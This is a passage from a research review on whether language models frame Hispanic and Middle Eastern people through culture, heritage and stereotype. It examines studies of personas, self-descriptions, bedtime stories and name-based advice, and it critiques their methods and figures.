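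Hispanic men scored about 25 points higher than otherwise identical White men in Ministral and about 9 points higher in Qwen, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. This fits the stereotype of the hot-blooded Latino, but the large gap in Ministral also reflects its unusually calm portrayal of White people. Averaged over gender, age and income, all three models gave Hispanic personas similar scores, between 97 and 103, but Ministral gave White personas only 76, while the other two models gave them about 95.

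Ministral and Qwen also rated Hispanic personas as more submissive than White ones, which fits less well with a fiery temper. All three models gave low-income personas the same combination of high aggression and high submissiveness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were attributing low social status in general to the low-income personas, and the same could be true of the Hispanic ones.

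A score like this measures how aggressive a persona is, but not why. A persona who blames an argument on Latin blood could get the same score as one who blames it on a bad day at work. None of the studies in this section had a model choose between culture, character and circumstance to explain what someone did, so they don't test for a default frame in its strongest sense, where a model uses culture to explain behavior.

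*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested how 19 models rated people with different names. Eighteen rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, and 17 rated them as more nurturing. The models also tended to rate them as more intelligent and more assertive, so the differences were not uniformly negative. These effects were all small, and few were statistically significant in any single model.

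Prompts that name a more specific Middle Eastern group can bring up class and occupation rather than culture. Aizaz and Nguyen (2026), in *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fill in short profiles of Palestinians and Israelis. Half of the 3,200 prompts mentioned the war in Gaza. The models almost always described Israelis as middle-class, and often as software engineers, designers or entrepreneurs. They described Palestinians as lower-class about as often as middle-class when the prompt didn't mention the war, but most models made them mainly lower-class when it did.

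The jobs followed the same pattern. Gemma and Qwen made more Palestinians scavengers, scrap metal collectors or water carriers when the prompt mentioned the war, while the jobs for Israelis barely changed. In Gemini's profiles of Palestinian children, street vendor and water carrier made up 42.5% of the answers. Aizaz and Nguyen point out that the war has forced many Palestinian children out of school and into work, so the answers are not entirely invented. The profiles had to give age, home, job, class and looks, which left little room for faith or family even if the models would otherwise have mentioned them.

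## Do people from these groups describe themselves that way?

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected self-descriptions from 126 people and had three models answer the same questions as imaginary people with the same characteristics. This tests whether the models' portrayals resemble what people write about themselves, which comparing Latino personas with White ones cannot do. When the models wrote as Hispanic people, they overused words such as "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "heritage". The Hispanic participants' distinctive words included "technical", "science" and "design", but also "lord" and "god".

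### The same six questions for people and models

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They filled in a form with their gender, age, nationality, race, occupation and relationship status. Then they described themselves, their aspirations, their defining traits, an average day, their core values and their skills. The researchers started with 141 people and removed 15 whose answers a detection program flagged as AI-written. Of the remaining 126, 21 were Hispanic or Latino and 23 were White.

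In spring 2025 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model wrote as each participant four times. It was given only the person's race at first, then race and age, then gender as well, and finally a full profile with occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas, twelve per participant.

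The researchers then looked for marked words, with White as the comparison group. The top ten for the models' Hispanic personas were "latino", "hispanic", "abuela", "spanish", "latina", "salsa", "cultural", "roots", "arroz" (rice) and "heritage". For the Hispanic participants they were "technical", "science", "lord", "god", "start", "design", "hope", "playing", "learning" and "freedom". None of the participants' ten words names a food, a relative or the group itself.

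A second analysis listed the words that carried the most weight in each group's texts, without using White as the comparison group. The lists for White and Hispanic human participants hardly differ, and ten of the 13 words on the White list, including "people", "work", "want" and "time", are also on the Hispanic list. The models' lists for the two groups share eight words, such as "community" and "work". The other eight words on the models' Hispanic list are "hispanic", "latino", "latina", "heritage", "vibrant", "cultural", "abuela" and "roots".

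"Family" is on the Hispanic participants' list, so it was reasonable for the models' portrayals to include it. But the other groups wrote about their relatives too. "Family" is also on the lists for Black and Asian participants, and the words that set White participants apart included "husband", "son" and "children". The models described different kinds of family for White and Latino personas. Their distinctive words for White personas included "husband" and "kids", the people someone might live with, while those for Latino personas included "abuela" and "roots", which refer to earlier generations.

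The models' lists for Latinos included rice and salsa, which did not stand out in the Hispanic participants' answers, but mostly left out religion. "Lord" and "god" stood out in those answers, yet in this study only Gemini's list had a religious word, "dios" (God).

The models also wrote more cheerfully than people did. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48, while White personas averaged 0.77 and White participants 0.59. The gap is wider for Hispanic people mainly because Hispanic participants wrote less positively than White participants, while the personas' scores were almost the same for both groups.

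### What a full profile changed

A model that knows only that someone is Hispanic has little else to write about. If that were the whole explanation, the cultural words should give way to other subjects once the model also knows the person's job. In an earlier version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025) listed the marked words for each level of detail, with all three models combined:

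| Information in the prompt | Hispanic personas | White personas |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | latino, abuela, con, spanish, hispanic, salsa, family, arroz, tamales, proud | pretty, white, honesty, midwest, town, try, hiking, guy, persona, straightforward |
| Full profile | hispanic, latina, mexico, latino, roots, spanish, family, cultural, abuela, vibrant | husband, bakery, white, clients, years, business, advisor, director, editor, weekend |

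With the full profile, the food words disappeared from the Hispanic list, along with "con" (with), which probably came from the names of dishes such as arroz con leche. But none of the ten words for Hispanic personas with a full profile are about jobs or business, compared with six of the ten for White personas with a full profile.

That contrast is less clear-cut than it looks. "Bakery" may come from a single participant's profile, which the three models together would have used for 18 answers. Each list also stops at ten words, so occupations could appear further down the Hispanic ranking. Still, no job-related word was distinctive enough to displace "roots" or "abuela" from the Hispanic list.

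The researchers published one set of matched answers, for a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects. She wrote that she was a single parent of five, loved her industry, volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about a grandmother, gospel music and Sunday dinners with cousins. Given her full profile, it mentioned engineering but tied her career to her race. It began "As an African American woman" and named resilience as a defining trait, earned over decades of often being the only woman and person of color in the room. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* notes that a real person might touch on one or two of the stereotypical topics, but generally not all of them.

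### How varied the answers were

The study also measured semantic diversity. These are the scores for people and for personas whose prompts gave only a race:

| | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.190 | 1.684 |
| People | 1.974 | 1.917 |

The models' score is 29% lower for Hispanic personas than for White ones, while the human participants' score is 3% higher for Hispanic people than for White people. The participants' scores therefore give no reason to expect Hispanic self-descriptions to be more alike, and the gap in the models' scores comes from the models.

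The scores themselves can't be right, though, at least not under the formula in the paper:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and each $e$ is the embedding of one text. The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for ones that point in opposite directions. Since $n$ texts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, $D$ is the average distance between the two texts in a pair.

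Two texts can be as far apart as 2, but the average distance across a whole group must be much lower. If the embeddings of texts B and C are both the opposite of text A's, they must be identical to each other. The sum of $n$ embeddings of length 1 has a squared length of $n$ plus twice the sum of all the pairs' cosines. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(n-1)$ and the average distance is at most $n/(n-1)$. That maximum is 1.05 for 21 texts and even closer to 1 for larger sets, and all four scores in the table are higher.

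The most likely explanation is that the researchers doubled the scores, as they did in their formulas for two related measures. Halving them brings all four within the limit. But the score for Hispanic participants would then be 0.987, meaning their answers were almost unrelated on average. That is hard to believe, since they all answered the same six questions. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing groups, because doubling would not change the ratios between them.

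Comparing models with people is also riskier because each race-only prompt described every Hispanic participant identically, whereas the human answers came from 21 people with different lives. Adding detail to the prompts raised the models' average score across all groups from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the 1.910 for people. The paper breaks the scores down by group only for race-only prompts, so it doesn't show whether a full profile narrows the gap between Hispanic and White personas.

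### How fair is the comparison?

The participants wrote little about their ethnicity, even though the form had reminded them of it by asking for their race just before the six questions. Asking may even have led them to mention it less, because someone who had just ticked "Hispanic or Latino" had already given the researchers that information.

The models' prompt asked them to pretend to be a persona and added that the answer "must reflect your persona strongly". The participants got no instruction to emphasize being Hispanic. A person given the models' prompt might also rely on stereotypes, such as putting on an accent or mentioning a grandmother.

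The White personas serve as a control because the models wrote them from the same prompt, including the instruction to reflect the persona strongly. If that instruction alone produced talk of heritage, it should have produced some for White people too, perhaps about Irish ancestors or Lutheran church suppers. The models' list of words for White personas does include "white", but the other words are about hiking, honesty and small towns. So the instruction may have amplified the pattern, but it can't explain why the pattern differs between the groups.

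This control can't show that the White personas are realistic. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how closely four models from 2023 resembled real people. They recruited 3,200 participants and compared each model's answers with what members of a group wrote as themselves and what outsiders wrote when they spoke for or about that group. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today.

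For White personas, the models' answers to that question were closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons across six measures of similarity and four models. On political questions, they were closer to the outsiders' in only 15 of 48. The researchers suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that uses the label. A White persona is therefore useful for checking what a prompt does to any label, but not as a standard for how an ordinary person writes.

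The models in the older study also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure and for nearly every group, including White people, so this lack of variety seems to affect all personas to some degree. The lower score for Hispanic personas in the newer study is in addition to this general effect.

The small human sample is a bigger problem. With only 21 Hispanic participants, one devout person who wrote "Lord" in several answers could put the word on the list. "Technical", "science" and "design" could likewise come from a few people with technical jobs, and Latinos who take paid online surveys may not be typical of Latinos in general. The absence of "heritage" from the list is stronger evidence than the presence of "science", because if most of the 21 had written about their heritage and most White participants had not, the word would probably have stood out.

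That absence is more telling because people chose their own label. The form had one list of races, with "Hispanic or Latino" as an option beside "White", so someone with a Cuban grandfather who doesn't think of himself as Latino would probably have ticked another box. Even among the 21 people who chose "Hispanic or Latino", the distinctive words were not about heritage.

There is no such evidence on whether Middle Eastern people lead with faith and hospitality when they describe themselves. The form had no box for them, so an Egyptian American would have had to choose "White", "Other" or another category that fitted badly. The study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson included neither Middle Eastern people nor Latinos.

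### When people imagine being someone else

A participant who describes an average day can draw on their own life, while a model has to invent the day. It would be fairer to compare models with people who also have to imagine the person they are describing.

In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White participants to answer a set of prompts twice, once as themselves and once as someone of the other race but the same gender. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell real identities from portrayed ones. Some of the words that best identified a portrayal were known stereotypes. White participants produced more stereotypes and generalisations than Black participants, and the texts in which White participants imagined being Black were the most stereotyped of the four sets.

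So when people have only a label and an instruction to imagine, they do something similar to what models do. The contrast between "abuela" and "science" therefore reflects less badly on the models, since part of it may come from the difference between inventing a life and reporting one, rather than from anything peculiar to models.

It probably isn't the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues took their human texts from this experiment, and the models' personas contained more stereotypes than those texts did, though only favourable ones. A person imagining being Black may produce an uglier stereotype than GPT-4 would, but the models used stereotypes more consistently.

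In the 2024 comparison, when models described life as a member of a group, their descriptions resembled outsiders' imitations on most measures for White people, nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. The researchers did not report this result for Black or Asian people, so the comparison does not show that models write like outsiders about every group.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Latino accountants would describe themselves, other accountants would imagine being Latino, and both groups would be told to make the Latino identity come through strongly. If both groups wrote about their grandmothers, the instruction would largely explain it. If only the non-Latino accountants did, the models' personas would seem to reflect an outsider's view of Latinos.

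### Isn't the frame accurate?

One view is that the models are only describing people as they tend to be. Many Latinos are close to their families, many Egyptians pray every day, and some of the Hispanic participants wrote about God. Leaving family and religion out of every portrait would also be inaccurate.

A trait can be common in a group without being the first thing its members would say about themselves. Only about a quarter of the Hispanic adults in Pew Research Center's October 2025 survey most often called themselves "Hispanic" or a similar term, though the label was accurate for all of them.

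Even that share probably overstates how often people describe themselves first by the label. Respondents said which of several labels they use, not whether they would mention one when introducing themselves. A woman who calls herself Latina when the subject comes up may still introduce herself by her job.

The same distinction applies to family. Suppose that 80 of 100 Latina accountants are close to their relatives, 40 of them mention it when they describe themselves, and 10 mention it first. If a model opens all 100 descriptions with family, it is accurate about 80 of the women, but only 10 would begin that way themselves. A survey that asks people how important their family is could confirm that 80 are close to their relatives, but it wouldn't measure how many mention family or how many mention it first.

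If a trait is common in a group, that can even be a reason not to lead with it. Information theory measures how much a reader learns from a fact as $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the reader assigned to it beforehand. Suppose 90% of the people in an Egyptian town are Muslim and 2% repair old radios. A reader who knows these figures learns about 0.15 bits from "she is Muslim" and about 5.6 bits from "she repairs old radios". Her faith may matter far more to her than radios do, so a description shouldn't aim only to be informative. But a description that contains only the most common traits does little to distinguish her from her neighbours.

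Traits that are each common in a group can be rare in combination. In a hypothetical group, 70% of people have each of five traits: they are religious, are close to their families, cook traditional food, love the group's music and speak its language at home. If these traits were independent, only about 17% of the group would have all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Such traits tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still below 70%. A persona who prays the rosary, is close to many cousins, cooks tamales, loves salsa and speaks Spanish at home may therefore be plausible in every detail and still describe a minority of the group.

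The objection is strongest when a model has to guess about one person. If 70% of a group are religious, a model that makes every persona religious will be right about a randomly chosen member 70% of the time. A model that makes a random 70% of its personas religious will be right only 58% of the time, because it will sometimes describe a religious person as secular or a secular person as religious. But making every persona religious leaves out the 30% of the group who are not, so anyone who relied on those personas to learn about the group would not learn that these people exist.

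## Does the frame carry over into stories?

A story gives a model more to write about than a self-description does, because the hero can want something, get into trouble and get out of it. With stories, researchers can also attach the label to someone other than the hero, such as the parent who asks for a bedtime story.

For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." Starting in September 2024, they collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mixtral. Most prompts gave the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion, but none described the hero, so the models could have left the family's background out of the story. The researchers checked 100 stories by hand, and 91 mentioned the family details from the prompt in their opening lines.

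### Deserts and villages

GPT-4o sorted the stories by landscape and by type of settlement, with "none" as an option for both. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the 135 stories for each kind of parent:

| Parent | Desert | Forest or other green place | Magical place | Village | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 76.3 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 48.9 | 27.4 |
| Latino | 0.7 | 43.7 | 13.3 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
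| White | 0.0 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| European American | 0.0 | 49.6 | 40.7 | 65.2 | 1.5 |
| Egyptian | 60.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Iraqi | 41.5 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 34.8 | 45.9 |
| Iranian | 15.6 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 37.0 | 25.9 |
| Mexican | 5.2 | 55.6 | 10.4 | 69.6 | 0.7 |
| Brazilian | 0.0 | 91.9 | 5.9 | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 0.0 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 77.8 | 0.7 |

The paper labels these columns with small pictures, so the reader has to infer which column is villages and which is cities. Only one order fits the paper's text, which says that villages dominate and that "city" is the word most closely associated with Middle Eastern nationalities.

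Three-quarters of the stories for Middle Eastern parents take place in a desert, and seven-eighths of those for Latino parents take place in a village. Most stories for White parents take place in a magical land with no settlement. The models also placed Middle Eastern people in deserts and villages in the personas, so their setting carries over into the stories.

The contrast between Latino and White parents depends partly on the label "White". "European American" describes many of the same people, yet 65% of the stories for European American parents take place in a village, compared with 19% for White parents. Stories for German parents are set in villages 78% of the time, more often than those for Mexican parents. "European American" and "German" both refer to a place of origin and "White" doesn't, so the models may be responding to any mention of origin, not to Latinos in particular.

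Magical settings are cultural too. In Mixtral's stories, "kingdom" and "prince" were among the words most associated with White parents, and Rooein and colleagues suggest that the magical settings come from Western fairy tales. An enchanted forest with a prince belongs to a European tradition, just as an oasis belongs to an Arabian one. English-speaking readers may not notice this because they are used to such settings in bedtime stories.

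Stories for parents who called themselves Middle Eastern had more uniform landscapes than stories for parents who named a country. A parent who uses the broad label will probably get a story set in a desert. Iranian parents got deserts only 16% of the time, less often than mountains, forests or magical places. Iraqi parents got cities more often than villages.

The preprint's table can't show where stories for Muslim parents take place, because its figures for Muslims are identical to those for mothers, presumably by mistake. The figures for Christians likewise repeat those for parents of unstated gender, and the figures for Hindus repeat those for fathers.

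### Which words and traits stand out

The researchers used correlations to find the words associated with each label. A correlation is 0 when a word's presence is unrelated to the label and 1 when the two always occur together. For Middle Eastern parents, the correlation was 0.87 for "desert" and 0.23 for "ancient". For parents with Middle Eastern nationalities, it was 0.35 for "carpet" and 0.28 for both "ancient" and "desert". For Latino parents, it was only 0.17 for "family" and 0.14 for "ancestor".

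These numbers are correlations, not percentages of stories. If six ethnic labels were equally common and a word appeared in 80% of the stories for one label and in none of the others, the correlation would be about 0.88, close to the figure for "desert". If the word appeared in 60% of the stories for one label and 38% of the rest, the correlation would be 0.17, the same as for "family". The desert is therefore common in stories for the Middle Eastern label and rare in the rest, while family is a theme that stories for Latino parents share with many others. "Ancestor" was much more strongly associated with African American parents, at 0.43.

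The word lists for individual models are more vivid. GPT-4o's words for Latino parents include "abuela" (0.46) and "colorful" (0.45), and its words for Middle Eastern parents include "oasis" and "prince". The grandmother from the Hispanic personas appears again, although GPT-4o was not asked to describe anyone.

The heroes' traits follow a similar pattern in stories for Latino parents but not in those for Middle Eastern parents. Heroes of stories for Latino parents tended to be family-oriented and loving. Those of stories for Middle Eastern parents tended to be wise, generous and selfless, and those of stories for White parents friendly, helpful and empathetic. Since wisdom and generosity aren't traits of heritage, the cultural frame in the Middle Eastern stories lies more in the landscape than in the hero. "Heritage" was most closely associated with the heroes of stories for Jewish and African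 American parents, and was prominent for Latino parents only in Llama's stories.

Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories about non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children do. Their results for South American nationalities don't fit this conclusion well. The top words in those stories are "flower", "forest", "clearing", "creature", "branch" and the name "Luna", which was also common in stories for European and North American parents. The heroes' most typical traits include "joyous" and "sparkling", and these heroes are more likely than others to have wings.

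This group appears to consist of Brazilians and Mexicans, the only Latin American nationalities in the study. Some of the nature words probably come from the Brazilian stories, 92% of which are set in a forest or another green place. The official US definition of "Latino" excludes Brazilians, so the two sets of results describe partly different people. But they also suggest that models associate the word "Latino" with family and "Brazilian" with nature.

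The stories also don't show the sameness that researchers found in personas. On a measure where higher scores mean more similar stories, stories for White parents scored 57%, and stories for Latino and Middle Eastern parents each scored 56%.

### Does naming any nationality bring on tradition?

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found that tradition is also common in American stories, so it isn't limited to stories about certain groups. In January 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, or 11,800 in total. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory.

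In most of the American stories, a woman returns from the big city to the small town where she grew up. The locals have lost touch with their history, or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a festival or another community event, the town revives, and she stays. Of the 50 titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train". A story for Ghana has nearly the same plot, but smartphones are drawing young people away from village traditions and the festival features traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit often warns the heroine that her village has fallen out of balance with nature.

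The strongest version of the claim about culture is that models use culture to explain what people do. This plot is relevant to that claim because tradition solves the problem in these stories, a role that counting words like "heritage" can't detect. But tradition also solves the problem in stories about Americans, so its presence in a Mexican or Egyptian story doesn't show that the model treats Mexicans or Egyptians differently.

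Rettberg based this finding on reading rather than a count, reading the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampling those of many other countries. The same content kept recurring after the first ten stories from each. The paper doesn't analyse any Latin American country in detail. It also covers only one small model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" is arguably asking for something typically Norwegian, while a Norwegian parent who asks for a story is not. The researchers also generated 50 stories with no nationality, and comparing those closely with the others could help settle whether the prompt was the cause.

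The Palestinian and Israeli stories fit even a war into the shared plot. Olive trees are the central symbol in both sets, and the Palestinian stories use the word "tree" more than those of any other country. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, people around the world protest in support, and years later a peace agreement lets them go home. In the Israeli stories, the conflict is more distant, and the opponent may be a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Many of the heroes have one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriend an Arab neighbour.

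These Palestinians have little in common with the ones in Aizaz and Nguyen's short profiles, who were often poor and sometimes collected scrap metal. The profiles had fields for job and class, while the stories had to have a theme and a happy ending. The stereotype a model produces seems to depend heavily on what the user asks it to write.

*Biased Tales* includes stories for American parents, but they may not be a reliable second test. The researchers seem to have counted stories from prompts that gave no nationality, including those for Latino and Middle Eastern parents, as American, British or Italian. The percentages for these three nationalities only work out if each had 720 stories, instead of the 135 for every other nationality. The extra stories add up to 1,755, exactly the number from prompts that gave no nationality. Counting them this way could also explain why Rooein and colleagues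 found the Italian stories the most varied, followed closely by the American and British ones.

The German stories don't have this problem, and they support Rettberg and Wigers, at least about villages. So do the Japanese stories, 82% of which take place in a village. Language models can therefore produce an old-fashioned rural world without a Latin American or Middle Eastern setting.

The kind of tradition still differs between groups. The American stories are nostalgic about a railway that stopped running a few decades ago, and they contain nothing supernatural or explicitly religious. In *Biased Tales*, the Middle Eastern world is ancient and has carpets and princes. An American child would recognise the small town as an idealised version of a real place, but a child in Baghdad probably wouldn't recognise the oasis. So in fiction, models don't bring up tradition only for certain groups,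 but there is still evidence that they place some groups further from modern life.

### Does more change than the names?

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can adapt a story to a country, templated and holistic, and illustrates them with stories about honesty. In the templated pair, only the details differ. A boy buys a sandwich in Chicago or a samosa in Bangalore, gets too much change and returns it. In the holistic pair, the American story is still about change in a café, but the Indian one follows a driver in Mumbai who turns around in heavy traffic to return a passenger's bag.

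To find out what kind of children's stories models write, researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and two versions of Llama 3 for stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories.

The researchers first scored every word by how much more often it occurred with a nationality than chance would predict. They then trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, which it did almost perfectly for GPT-4o mini. They blanked out the highest-scoring words, a few more each time, until the classifier did no better than guessing. They had to blank out 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models.

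The stories looked more alike after the national words were removed. The similarity score for two stories on the same topic was the number of four-word sequences they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-4o mini, the average score for stories from different countries rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Two stories for the same country scored only slightly higher, at 2.5%. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared for all 193 nationalities.

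Bhatt and colleagues conclude that models mostly insert names, foods and places into a shared template. The overlap between countries supports this, but the classifier test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The classifier learned from complete stories, so it could rely on easy clues such as names. It failed when those clues were blanked out, but this doesn't show that the stories were otherwise the same. A classifier trained on the blanked-out stories might still have found differences.

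The other problem is that 11% of a vocabulary can be a lot of words. A vocabulary counts each distinct word once, so if the stories used 40,000 different words, the researchers would have blanked out 4,400 for each country. Those could include "heritage" and "ancestors" as well as "Mateo" and "tamales". The method treats all of them as national markers, so it can't separate themes from names.

Still, Bhatt and colleagues' result fits poorly with Rettberg and Wigers's finding that culture drives the plot. The prompts may explain the difference. Bhatt and colleagues gave the model a topic, so a story for an Egyptian child about honesty had to be about honesty, and the model could use Egypt just for the names and food. Rettberg and Wigers gave only a nationality, so the nationality became the topic. If this is right, models use a cultural frame in fiction partly because the prompt gives them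 nothing else to write about. No study has tested this by giving the same model both kinds of prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues also checked the national words against a list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness, from −1 (inoffensive) to 5 (very offensive). For GPT-4o mini, Syria and Tunisia had the highest averages, at 3.67, and El Salvador and Ecuador were among several countries at 2.67. The 19 countries with averages above zero were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

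These averages are probably based on very few words. Even for Australia, which had the most matches, fewer than 2% of the national words were on the list of stereotypes. The ten highest averages are also multiples of one-third, as they would be if each came from a single word rated by three people. A high score for Syria may therefore mean that one offensive word appeared among its markers, not that stories for Syrian children are generally insulting.

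### Religion, language and gender

Most of these studies used English prompts and varied one label at a time. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 nationalities with six religions, two social classes and different kinds of parent and child. The nationalities include Egyptian, Iranian, Saudi, Mexican, Brazilian and Argentine. Three small models wrote a total of 349,920 stories, covering every combination in eight languages, including Arabic and Spanish.

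This design pairs every nationality with every religion equally often, so the prompts include Saudi Buddhists and Mexican Muslims. It can therefore separate religion from region, which the persona studies could not. In stories from Llama 3.1, words such as "obedient" and "diligent" were more common when the parent was Muslim, and affectionate and playful words were more common when the parent was Christian, a difference that nationality can't explain.

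Obedience is a less flattering theme than the faith and hospitality in the Middle Eastern personas. It may also matter more in a bedtime story than a desert setting does, because it concerns how a child should behave. But the paper highlights this contrast in only one of its three models and doesn't report its size.

The prompts also limit what the data can show about the cultural frame. Each prompt said the family follows a religious "tradition", even for atheists, so the models had a reason to write about tradition whatever the country. The researchers focused on gender and don't report whether deserts appeared more often when the parents were Middle Eastern, or villages when they were Latin American.

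They compared how models wrote for boys and for girls in each language. Llama 3.1's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and was sometimes nearly the opposite. Qwen 3's patterns were similar in most languages. These comparisons concern gender, but they suggest that findings from the English studies may not hold in other languages. A finding about English stories for Mexican parents, for example, may not apply to stories that a mother in Mexico City requests in Spanish.

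*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and covers the newest models, but it provides the least evidence about heritage. It analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which have since had successors. The prompts covered 35 countries, including Mexico, Colombia, Iran and Egypt. Every prompt described the family as one that "descends from a rich culture" in that country, so a story full of heritage would be following the prompt and would not show that the model emphasises heritage by default.

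The researchers counted words related to agency (initiative and independence) and communion (warmth and care for others). Overall, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. The direction was the same for all 35 countries, but the gap in agency words was largest for Iran, at about 16%, and almost zero for the Philippines.

The Iranian result could reflect a stereotype about how Iranian families treat daughters, since the models received the same instructions for every country, but the evidence for this is weak. The study didn't establish that the gap for Iran differed significantly from the gaps for other countries. Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories and judged which child's story showed more initiative, and their judgements agreed only weakly with the word counts. A story about a daughter may use fewer words like "brave"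 and still show her making all the decisions.

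## Does a name alone bring on the frame?

Few people state their ethnicity when they ask a chatbot what to cook, but many chatbots have access to their users' names. People sign the emails they want help with or paste in a CV, and some chatbots store facts about a user between conversations. In 2024 OpenAI found that the user's name was the most common fact in ChatGPT's memory. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that a first name alone was enough to change a model's advice, though the effect was small for most names.

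### Ordinary requests with a name attached

The researchers took the 30 most popular first names among Facebook users in each of 30 countries, with equal numbers of men's and women's names. They wrote open questions about food and drink, clothing, and traditions without mentioning any country. Four openly available models (Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse and a small DeepSeek model) answered each question both without a name and after an introduction that gave a name ("My name is ...") and asked for help. The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-4o mini.

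Suppose someone asks a model what to cook for friends on Saturday. If the model doesn't know the user's name, it might suggest lasagne, a vegetable curry and roast chicken. If it knows the user is called María, it might suggest tacos, then enchiladas. These answers are invented, but the researchers give tacos for a user called María as one example of the problem.

Another model, a larger Llama, labelled each answer with the country it favoured, if any, giving the most weight to the first suggestion. An answer that drew on several cultures, like the one with lasagne and curry, counted as neutral. For each name, the researchers took the share of answers that favoured a country and subtracted the share that favoured it when no name was given. If 16% of Juan's answers favoured Mexico and 2% of answers without a name did, Juan's score for Mexico would be 14 percentage points.

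Korean and Japanese names had some of the highest scores, and Indian and Russian names also scored high. Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names sometimes scored below zero, meaning that models suggested things from those countries less often than they did with no name. The next table shows scores for some names that are popular in more than one country:

| Name | Rise in answers favouring each country, in percentage points |
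|---|---|
| Juan | Mexico 13.9, United States 11.3, Spain 6.2, Peru 3.0 |
| Jose | Mexico 12.6, United States 12.3, Spain 4.6, Brazil 3.9, Peru 2.9 |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5, United States 9.1, Italy 9.0, Spain 4.7, Brazil 3.0, Peru 2.0, Portugal 0.8 |
| Fatma | Turkey 10.9, Egypt 2.5 |
| Ali | Turkey 7.3, Iran 4.7, Morocco 3.5, Egypt 2.2 |
| Mohammed | Morocco 6.9, Egypt 5.0 |
| Maryam | Iran 6.6, Morocco 2.0 |
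| Ahmed | Morocco 2.8, Egypt 0.9 |
| James | United States 12.2, United Kingdom 5.5, Ireland 3.4, Canada 0.6 |
| Jun | Japan 19.5, China 10.1, Philippines 2.8 |

Latin American names led to Mexican suggestions more often than Arabic names led to Moroccan or Egyptian ones. The name Juan made answers that favoured Mexico more likely, but most answers still did not favour it.

The scores for Arabic names may be too low. The judge looked for one country at a time, so it might count a menu of hummus, kofta and couscous as neutral because the dishes come from several countries, even though a user called Ahmed would probably notice what they have in common. Names found in only one country drew more cultural answers than shared names (7% against 4%), so more distinctively Persian or Mexican names might score higher than those in the table.

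Models gave James American suggestions about as often as they gave Jose Mexican ones, so by this measure they make cultural assumptions about unmarked names too. But James and Jose got American suggestions about equally often, so the American scores may have little to do with whether a name sounds Hispanic.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 300 answers, and its 9% error rate is higher than most of the scores for Arabic names. The subtraction cancels out only the errors that are equally common with and without a name.

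Questions containing the word "tradition" produced far more cultural answers than other questions when the user gave a name, but hardly any when the user didn't. A request for a traditional breakfast doesn't specify whose tradition, so a name is a reasonable clue if there is no other. A name is a worse reason to change an answer about what to wear to the office. Across all the clothing questions, the average share of answers that favoured the name's country rose from 0.1% to 5% when the user gave a name.

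### How names mislead

Even a model that recognises a name can link it to the wrong country. Juan is a popular name in Peru, but a Peruvian Juan is much more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Peruvian ones, and an Egyptian called Ali is more likely to get Turkish ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because the model treats a name that several countries share as if it belonged mainly to one of them.

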